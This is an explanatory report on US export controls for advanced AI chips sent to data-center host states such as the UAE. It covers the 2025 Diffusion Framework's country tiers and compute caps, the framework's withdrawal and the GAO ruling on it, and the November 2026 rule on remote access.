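# Security commitments by data-center host states in exchange for advanced AI chips

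## Why countries that host data centers must bargain for AI chips

Advanced AI chips are processors specialized for training and running AI models. US companies design most of them, and the United States controls their export. A country that wants a large AI data center on its territory (a host state) therefore needs the consent of the US government, which sets conditions on how the operator protects the building and the chips, who may use the chips, and who owns the operator. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the main cases so far.

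On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Framework), a worldwide licensing system that rationed chips by country. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it also told its officials not to enforce requirements that were to take effect two days later. The United States reached AI agreements with Gulf governments the same month. In July 2026, BIS issued a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*,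 that allows UAE government agencies and a short list of companies to receive advanced chips without a license.

### Why one data center needs so many chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up. Many chips can share this work, so developers link them into clusters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that Ansari (2026) discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022 that is still a common benchmark, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach the EU threshold, while 10,000 would take about twelve days.

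Frontier training runs have since grown well past that level, and Ansari estimates that the computing they use doubles about every six months. A run a hundred times larger than the EU threshold would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost four months, even at a peak speed that no real cluster sustains. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes still more chips. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed, but the number remains in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

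This scale is also part of the reason governments control chips and mostly leave data and algorithms alone. Large clusters use so much power that they are hard to hide. A government can also withhold chips from a buyer, which it can hardly do with a published algorithm, and it can calculate how many operations a given stock of chips can perform.

### How US law applies to chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a control on goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, exists to cover such goods. Under the rule, an item made outside the United States falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that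 factory, is the product of such technology. Essential equipment includes testing machines. Practically every advanced AI chip meets one of these conditions, because chip designers rely on American design software and chip factories rely on American tools.

For AI chips, the rule adds a second test based on the chip's destination. In the November 2024 version, the chip had to be bound for a country on certain US lists, or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Diffusion Framework replaced the country lists with "any location worldwide" (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). Both versions also cover chips already mounted in servers.

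A host state cannot avoid US export regulations by ordering chips directly from the Taiwanese factory or from a reseller in a third country, because the regulations also cover reexports. But not every item covered by the regulations needs a license. The exporter has to determine separately whether one is required, based on the type of item, the destination, the user and the intended use.

### Licenses, country groups and the measure of computing power

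A BIS license permits a particular transaction. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, an application for advanced chips must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. An operator that builds in stages may therefore have to apply to BIS again at each stage.

A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. The exporter must still keep records and sometimes obtain a signed statement from the recipient. An exception is therefore different from having no license requirement. Press coverage of the UAE rule blurred the two, as the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) discusses. Under that rule, the UAE's Ministry of Defense needs no license for AI chips, but it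 depends on an exception, and must meet the attached conditions, for controlled military items.

A host state gains more from no longer needing officials in Washington to approve each shipment than from the reduction in paperwork. In the UAE rule, BIS estimates that the change will spare exporters about 50 applications a year, each of which takes about half an hour to file.

A destination's treatment under US export law depends first on its country group. Each group has a letter and a number, and a country can be in several at once. Countries in group A:5 have access to the widest range of exceptions; the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the group as generally reserved for close allies and partners. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns: national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), and missile technology (D:4).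 D:5 contains countries under arms embargo, including China.

BIS currently enforces the license requirement for advanced chips on destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belong to one of the favored groups, A:5 or A:6. It also enforces the requirement on any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates. Until July 2026 the UAE was in D:3 and D:4, and a data center in Abu Dhabi needed a chip license because of the D:4 listing, which concerns missiles. The July rule moved the country to A:5, which would ordinarily have ended the requirement, but BIS kept it for the UAE by name and exempted only the approved recipients.

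To count chips against a limit, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which became central to the legal definition of an advanced chip with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the chip's maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

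Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The H100 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both. A data center with 100,000 H100s holds about 1.58 billion TPP. An exception for small orders in the Diffusion Framework allowed a single recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

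### The four parties and their interests

The United States, as the supplier, wants above all to keep advanced computing from China's military. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) argued that Beijing had put vast resources into modernizing its military, including through a strategy of "military-civil fusion" that joins civilian industry to the armed forces. Controls aimed at China alone do not prevent diversion, in which chips or access to their computing power go to a party that Washington has not authorized. For example, a shipment can go to a trading company in a permitted country and continue to China from there. The UAE, with its ports and airlines, is an obvious route. BIS, which keeps an export control officer there, mentions in its July 2026 rule the risk that "illicit procurement networks" will exploit the country's logistics links.

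Ansari criticizes export controls for relying on abilities they do not provide: verifying who uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted parties from renting the same computing power remotely. Much of what Washington asks of host states and operators is meant to fill these gaps.

Yet the United States also wants to sell. In the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) connected the UAE's better treatment with revenue for American technology companies and with the country's growing role in US strategy toward Iran. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, adds that chip access goes with an Emirati commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. Washington would therefore also lose something by refusing,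 which gives a rich and friendly host state some leverage.

A host state mostly offers physical advantages. Harithas (2025) observes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that data centers tend to be built in places with cheap power, few obstacles to construction and generous financial incentives. The difficulty for Washington is that such places may not share its priorities and may be open to Beijing's influence. In return for hosting, the state expects investment and local computing power for its own companies and ministries.

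A host state's chief fear is dependence on a supply that another government can stop. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a recent case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Chips already installed in a data center, unlike those models, would keep working after a rule change, but the host could still lose its next delivery. That matters because each generation of models takes more computing than the last. Host states also have few alternative suppliers, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of frontier computing power,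 according to the paper. It recommends that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, among other measures.

The operator is the company that owns or runs the data center, but several companies may share that role. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognized in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that one firm may own the building, another the chips, and others may handle physical security or control access to the systems. Under the framework, BIS wanted the chips' owner to apply for approval and to identify the other firms whenever the owner could not vouch for their part itself. An operator wants chips to arrive on schedule in a building it has already financed, and it wants a lasting approval. The approvals that two Emirati operators, G42 and Core42, hold under the July 2026 rule expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.

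The remote customer, such as a bank, a ministry or a developer training a new model, rents computing power over a network (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) and never holds a chip. A developer renting this way worries that someone with access to the machines, such as the operator's staff or perhaps the host government, will copy its model weights, because whoever copies the weights has the model. The US government shares this worry when the model is American.

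The data centers' customers are a further concern. When a Chinese-owned company rents chips in a third country, no hardware crosses a border and no exporter files anything. In the Diffusion Framework, BIS told IaaS providers to treat it as a warning sign if a training job would produce an export-controlled model for a company from outside a list of trusted countries. BIS said that helping with such a job created a "substantial risk" that the model's weights would go to a destination that required a license. An operator can check its customers, but Ansari points out that a customer rejected by one provider can split its work among several others.

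### Duties on companies and duties on states

Most of today's obligations fall on companies. The regulations are addressed to whoever handles the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* refers throughout to "your item", "your activity" and "your obligations". The exporter applies for the license, and the recipient may have to sign a promise. Under one exception in the Diffusion Framework, the recipient had to agree in writing not to pass the chips on to unauthorized parties or rent them to companies from outside the trusted countries for training controlled models. If the recipient broke that promise, BIS could act against it under US law, wherever it was.

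A duty on a state is a promise by the host government about its own conduct: to criminalize chip smuggling and prosecute it, to admit foreign inspectors, or not to force operators to hand over customers' data. Companies cannot fulfill these promises. An operator can secure its site and vet its customers, but it has no authority over the host country's police or customs service, and a contract gives it little protection if the government decides to seize the machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company or cut off its supply, but to enforce a government's promises, the United States has to rely on diplomacy and the threat of withholding the next shipment.

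The July 2026 rule involves both a promise by a state and conditions on recipients of controlled goods. BIS justified the UAE's promotion partly by "the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls", but that commitment appears in the rule's explanatory text. The operative provisions name approved recipients and set conditions on shipments to them. UAE agencies accept those conditions when they receive controlled goods, as any other recipient would. The rule does not separately oblige the UAE to police its territory, or the United States to keep supplying it. BIS issued the rule without a proposal or a public comment period, as US export control law allows, and could withdraw the favorable treatment in the same way.

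## How the 2025 Diffusion Framework sorted countries and rationed chips

From October 2023, the license requirement for advanced American-designed AI chips depended mainly on the destination's country group. A company in Warsaw could buy the chips without a license, while a company in Abu Dhabi could not. In January 2025, BIS issued the Diffusion Framework, which extended the requirement to every destination but relaxed it to very different degrees depending on the country, the size of the order and the operator.

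### Why BIS wanted a worldwide requirement

The earlier controls rested on a finding that even a few advanced chips could help the armed forces of certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also addressed large quantities of chips in other countries. BIS considered a cluster big enough to train a leading model a risk even in a friendly country, because someone might steal the model or divert the chips. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the old rules did not cover. A worldwide license requirement would let the agency see where the chips went and attach conditions to any large sale.

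BIS also required a license for the weights of some AI models for the first time. The requirement covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers had not published the weights ("controlled models" below). BIS exempted an unpublished model if it was less capable than the best published one, since nobody would gain much by stealing it.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The withdrawal came before that deadline, so the caps described here had little time to affect orders.

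### Eighteen partners and the embargoed countries

BIS drew up a new list of favored partners instead of using Country Group A:5. The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS required that the government have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and that the country have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. An outsider could roughly check the first criterion by looking at a country's laws and enforcement, but the second is mostly a political judgment. BIS published no scores for either.

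Buyers in these countries could use a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Each buyer had to certify, once, that without BIS's permission it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the favored countries or rent them to such companies for training controlled models. Once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certification to BIS. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the rule, overstated these buyers' freedom by summarizing their position as "no restrictions".

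The exception also required the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent to be in favored countries. A German subsidiary of an Emirati group would have needed a license or another exception for chips that a German-owned company could import under this one.

Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5 were at the other extreme. Covington lists 23 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing presumption of denying applications to supply data-center chips to these places or to companies headquartered in them.

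### The routes into the middle group

Every other country fell into a large middle group, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland, the Baltic states and most other members of the European Union. Buyers in this group had several ways to obtain chips. The largest quantities were open to validated end users (VEUs), operators that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment.

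| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Approximate H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for the whole country | 100,000 |
| National VEU | 633 million TPP at the start of 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, for each operator in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
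| Universal VEU | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

The White House expected the exception for small orders to cover the overwhelming majority of purchases, such as those by universities and hospitals. To prevent abuse, BIS counted all purchases under one ultimate parent together, so a corporate group could not multiply its quota through subsidiaries. The chips also had to go directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit. An exporter had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is only about 200 H100s.

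These small orders did not count toward the national allocation. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying the maximum of 1,700 H100s, could have brought 51,000 into a country in one year, slightly more than the allocation for all three years. For the exception to work as intended, BIS would have had to detect a single buyer ordering through several companies. A separate exception covered chips that private companies needed for development, manufacturing or storage. It excluded government-controlled companies and did not allow buyers to train models on the chips.

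### The national allocation

The AGORA copy of the regulation gives the allocation as 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. That equals 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, the same number that Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports. The allocation capped installed chips over the whole period and did not reset each year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that later failed or left the country stopped counting.

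Every country in the middle group had the same allocation, whatever the size of its population or economy. Within a country, all buyers without VEU status drew on one pool. BIS would presume approval of applications until it had licensed the full amount, and after that its policy was to deny them. It planned to publish the running totals. It also made these licenses valid for one year instead of the usual four, which limited how long a buyer could hold part of the allocation without taking delivery.

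BIS expected the allocation to be enough for "any AI models short of the frontier". But a single buyer that obtained all 50,000 H100s and linked them into one cluster could in theory have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a controlled model, in about 23 days. Real clusters run well below peak speed, so the job might have taken about two months. Such a run was unlikely because banks, ministries and cloud companies would all be competing for the same chips, and because BIS could attach conditions to each license.

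A government could raise the ceiling by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips. If the US government found the assurances adequate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would add the country to a second list and increase its allocation by up to 100 percent. The January 2025 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) contains both lists but names no countries on the second, so no government had yet taken up the offer.

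### Universal and national status for operators

BIS had created a VEU program for data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Framework split it into a universal and a national version. Under both, a company that operated chips for their owner needed its own authorization. Applicants for either had to meet a long list of security standards covering buildings, networks, staff and ownership.

Universal status was for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but the company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. BIS committed not to add conditions beyond its published guidelines when it granted the original application, and aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

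National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which made it the main route for an Emirati or Saudi operator. A company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. BIS could impose further requirements depending on the location, and it did not commit to deciding within 30 days.

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the national caps about twelve months behind that estimate, a lag it equated with one generation of models. The cap for each operator rose every quarter, from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year and 270,000 by the end of 2026. An approved operator could therefore grow quickly but was supposed to remain a generation behind. The schedule depended on the accuracy of BIS's forecast, and BIS declined to set figures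 beyond 2027 because the industry was changing too fast.

Chips that went to validated end users (VEUs) did not count toward the national allocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its FAQ. A country could have several national VEUs, each with its own cap. Three of them could together have installed 960,000 H100 equivalents in one host state by 2027, more than nineteen times the basic national allocation. The framework therefore set a low ceiling for buyers that BIS had not vetted and a much higher one for each operator that it had, with no overall limit for any country. BIS said the allocations were partly meant to encourage operators to qualify for VEU status.

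Even a validated operator needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the favored countries, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside them. Without that permission, it could still run finished models for customers in the middle group and adapt a controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

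### How the geographic limits worked

Each universal VEU's limits were shares of its total AI computing power, including that of its parent and subsidiaries. The limits appear in paragraph 6 of the guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security published as Supplement No. 10.

Suppose that a US company owns the equivalent of one million H100s:

- It may place at most 50 percent outside the United States, or 500,000.
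- It may place at most 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 partners, or 250,000.
- It may place at most 7 percent in any single country outside that favored group, or 70,000.

If the company puts 250,000 chips in the middle group, it has only 250,000 left for countries such as Japan and Germany, because both amounts count toward the 500,000. It must also spread those 250,000 middle-group chips across at least four host states, since three could hold no more than 210,000. A French company with the same number of chips would face the same 25 and 7 percent limits but would not have to keep half of its chips in the United States or France.

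Because the limits were percentages, they favored the largest cloud companies. To place 100,000 H100 equivalents in the UAE, a company had to own more than 1.4 million worldwide, while a company that owned 100,000 could place only 7,000 there. Smaller American operators might have preferred national status, which was also open to them. In 2027 the national cap of 320,000 would have exceeded the 7 percent limit for any company with fewer than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents.

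The percentages also made a host state's data-center growth depend on construction in other countries. An American cloud company could expand in Abu Dhabi only as fast as it expanded elsewhere, mainly in the United States and the partner countries. Even if the UAE sped up its own permits and power connections, it might still have to wait for construction in Virginia or Texas.

### Why national status depended on an agreement between governments

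Under paragraph 12 of the same guidelines, a company from the middle group could obtain national status only if its government had a "government-to-government arrangement" with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the national VEUs' status and, "as appropriate", stop universal VEUs from operating in the country.

The requirement makes sense given the criteria for the 18 partners. BIS had already concluded that those governments were taking measures against diversion. It had made no such finding about governments in the middle group, and only those governments could provide the missing assurance for companies based there. The White House described the arrangements as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States, a much broader aim than guarding chips.

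The regulation is less clear on whether these assurances were always required. Its section on applications provides only that the two governments' assurances "may be sought" before BIS grants national status, so Covington told clients that BIS would require them "in some cases". Paragraph 12 has no such qualification. If the assurances were mandatory, an Emirati operator had to wait for a diplomatic agreement rather than apply on its own merits. BIS withdrew the rule without resolving the question.

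Either government could end the arrangement, but a host that withdrew put its own operators' chip supply at risk, whereas the United States stood to lose some sales and influence. Paragraph 12 sets no notice period and lists no acceptable grounds for withdrawal, so an operator that had followed every rule could have lost its status over a dispute between the two governments, although BIS was not required to revoke it.

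### The dispute over ranking countries

The main argument for the framework from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was that it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread more widely. He made this argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS also argued that if the largest clusters and newest models spread in stages, governments would have time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections.

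BIS also accepted that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It allowed them to do both within percentage limits and under security conditions. But the limit of 7 percent per country was meant to prevent concentration, and it was the same whether a site was well or poorly guarded.

The other main argument for the tiers was that they gave the United States leverage. A country that can buy all the chips it wants has little reason to tighten its export controls at Washington's request. Under the framework, a government could double its national allocation by giving assurances, and its companies could obtain far more by accepting American security standards. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, presented this as a balance between the threat from adversaries and allies' wish to share in the benefits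 of AI.

Support also came from the AI company Anthropic, which opposed a delay, arguing that it would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic thought that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, so controls would be most useful if they applied immediately. Anyone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept diplomatic harm in order to apply the controls a few months sooner.

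Critics focused mainly on these drawbacks. Harithas called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" but expected Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members on the alliance's eastern flank, to bitterly resent being placed in the middle group. Combs (2025), in *US chip export ‘AI diffusion’ rules are under the microscope*, reported in the UAE's press on a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that also published Harithas's analysis. It described the framework as "sweeping" and "interventionist", far broader than the earlier restrictions on China and a few other countries.

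The ranking also divided the European Union's single market. Ten of the 27 members were on the favored list, including Germany but not Poland. A German company that had bought chips under the exception for partners could not pass them to a Polish company without permission from Washington, although both countries belong to the same customs union. It also could not rent them to a Polish developer for training a controlled model.

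The Trump administration took up the complaint about how the rule ranked countries when it decided to withdraw it. BIS had drawn up the ranking in January. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency then argued that the framework burdened industry unnecessarily and had strained relations with partners relegated to "second-tier" status.

Defenders could reply that the middle group was far from blacklisted, because small orders needed no license, BIS would presume approval for larger ones up to the allocation, and a Polish company could apply for national status. These provisions answer the complaint about supply better than the complaint about rank. A government that gave every assurance Washington wanted would have moved to the second list and received up to twice the allocation, but the regulation contained no procedure for joining the 18. The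 framework also introduced a license requirement for Poland, which had not faced one before. The UAE, which had needed licenses since 2023, gained a published allocation and a defined route to much larger quantities.

Critics also worried that middle-group countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Harithas did not think that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could replace Nvidia in the short term, since it was at least one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing capacity. Anthropic similarly judged that Chinese chips could nominally compete on computing power but used much more electricity and were hard to produce in quantity. A buyer that Washington refused in 2025 would therefore have found it difficult to fill a large data center with Chinese chips.

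Harithas was more concerned about how these countries would adapt over several years. A government that has learned its supply depends on an American list has a reason to support an alternative, even while it is still worse. The framework could have made the choice starker, because a validated operator had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment. Washington saw this as part of the deal's value, but a host state would be giving up its fallback for a supply that the United States could still cut off. BIS withdrew the framework after four months, too soon to tell whether such countries would have accepted those terms or looked elsewhere.

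## How the framework was withdrawn and which rules apply now

BIS stopped applying the Diffusion Framework in May 2025 but did not repeal it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, the published regulations still described a worldwide licensing system, while the agency enforced the narrower earlier controls. The rule that repealed the framework also added license requirements, including one for five countries that had not needed licenses before.

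### The announcement of May 2025

The withdrawal began with a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS objected that the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened industry and strained relations with "second-tier" countries. It did not single out the security standards for data centers. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, ordered that the framework not be enforced. The agency planned to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and to issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

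Some of the press mistook the announcement for the repeal itself. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that the administration had "formally scrapped" the controls. In the web version of its release, Commerce "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version it "initiated" one. The department later explained that it had only begun the rescission, and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

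The promise not to enforce the framework was clear for its prohibitions, but it left operators unsure about its permissions. BIS did not explain in the release whether a buyer could still use the exception for small orders, or whether an Emirati company could still apply for national VEU status.

### What BIS continued to enforce

The older controls stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), exporters at the time still needed licenses to ship advanced chips to China, to most countries in the Middle East, and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent in China. A Polish company could therefore keep buying without a license, while an Emirati company still needed one, though it no longer faced a national cap.

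The framework's drafting caused confusion about the license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023 as a separate control on certain buyers. In January 2025 the framework moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether it had also stopped enforcing the older control. If it had, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could have bought the chips without a license.

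A year later, on May 31, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied, because the non-enforcement policy covered only the part of the worldwide requirement that the framework had added. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the same applied to servers and other products containing the chips. Data centers that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice".

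BIS also issued three guidance documents alongside the May 2025 announcement. In one, it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US export rules. Another covered how to prevent diversion. The third dealt with data centers that trained AI models for Chinese companies. BIS treated supplying chips for such work as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, and a foreign company that did the training could be added to the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that exporters generally cannot supply without a license. The guidance did not impose a general ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

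### The Government Accountability Office's objection

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether BIS should have sent its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit every new rule to both houses and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

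In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, 2026, GAO found that the announced repeal was not yet a final action because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out, so Congress had nothing to review. But GAO found that the announced order not to enforce the framework was final and counted as a rule that BIS had to submit.

Commerce had argued that the order was only a first step and simply told the public how the agency would use its discretion. The GAO replied that the order was not a draft or a proposal and was not part of any procedure that might still change it. It also distinguished between postponing the enforcement of a duty and setting the duty aside. In 2024 the Education Department had temporarily shielded student borrowers from the penalties for missed payments, but they still owed the money and interest still accrued.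 By contrast, exporters covered by the framework no longer had to apply for licenses or file reports. Commerce also weakened its case by telling the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the framework was still legally in effect and that no valid action had exempted companies from complying. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. BIS's guidance of May 31 still relied on the non-enforcement policy. BIS was thus openly allowing exporters to violate the published regulation, for example by shipping chips to Warsaw without a license.

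The GAO was protecting Congress's right to review rules, which is of little use to a host state. No foreign government had agreed to the framework, so none could insist that BIS keep it, repeal it or give notice of a change. Most countries in the middle group gained from the suspension because they escaped the caps. But a government that had started to tighten its own export controls to earn a doubled allocation would have lost that reward immediately. Anyone financing a large data center over ten or fifteen years would also have wanted more secure relief, because the text was still in the regulations and BIS could have resumed enforcing it by reversing an instruction to its own staff.

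### The search for a replacement

The administration initially seemed to prefer separate deals over a new worldwide system. Capacity Media reported that the administration planned to negotiate chip access country by country, and that Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia within hours of the withdrawal.

In July 2025, President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes foreign sales rather than rationing them as the framework did. Groups of companies propose packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it selects, for instance with financing. The order required participants to comply with export controls, so a place in the program does not replace a chip license.

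BIS meanwhile relaxed its policy toward China itself in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Another requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

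None of this was the general replacement that BIS had promised. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compared the agency to someone who threw out a toaster before buying another. It reports that in the meantime, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centers there to rent computing power to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves.

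### The repeal of November 2026

BIS repealed the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication, November 19, 2026. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

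The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the country tiers, the exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the control on model weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal also removed the VEU program for data centers, which predated the framework. Operators can therefore no longer earn a standing approval by meeting a published list of security standards. The UAE's approved entities have a similar approval, but BIS chose them by name.

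BIS kept two parts of the framework, the exception for chips used in development and manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

An exporter now has to consider the destination, where the buyer is headquartered and who the data center's customers are. The exporter needs a license if any row of this table applies and the exemption does not.

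| What triggers the requirement | Where or to whom it applies | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Country group | Destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| Country named in the rules | The UAE | Transactions involving only approved entities |
| Country named as a diversion risk | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, subject to reporting |
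| Buyer's headquarters | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate | Only where a specific license exception applies |
| Data center's customers | Any data center outside the United States that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |

Before November 2026, the destination-based license requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Adding five more countries matters most to local operators. A Malaysian company needed no license before 2025. The framework set a national allocation for Malaysia in January of that year, but BIS declined to enforce it, and the company kept buying without a license. Since November 19, 2026, it has needed one. An American cloud company building in Malaysia does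 not need a license if it meets the reporting conditions and stays below the limit on Chinese customers. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Under the new rule, the Commerce Department also intends to monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower place in the US export control system. The Diffusion Framework had rewarded host governments for giving assurances. Washington now expects them to prevent evasion whether or not they have promised anything, and the rule's summary mentions penalties for failure but no reward for success.

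### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the framework would have let one buyer import each year under the exception for small orders. Capacity at linked sites counts toward one total, so an operator serving Chinese customers with 400 H100s at each of two connected data centers would exceed the limit.

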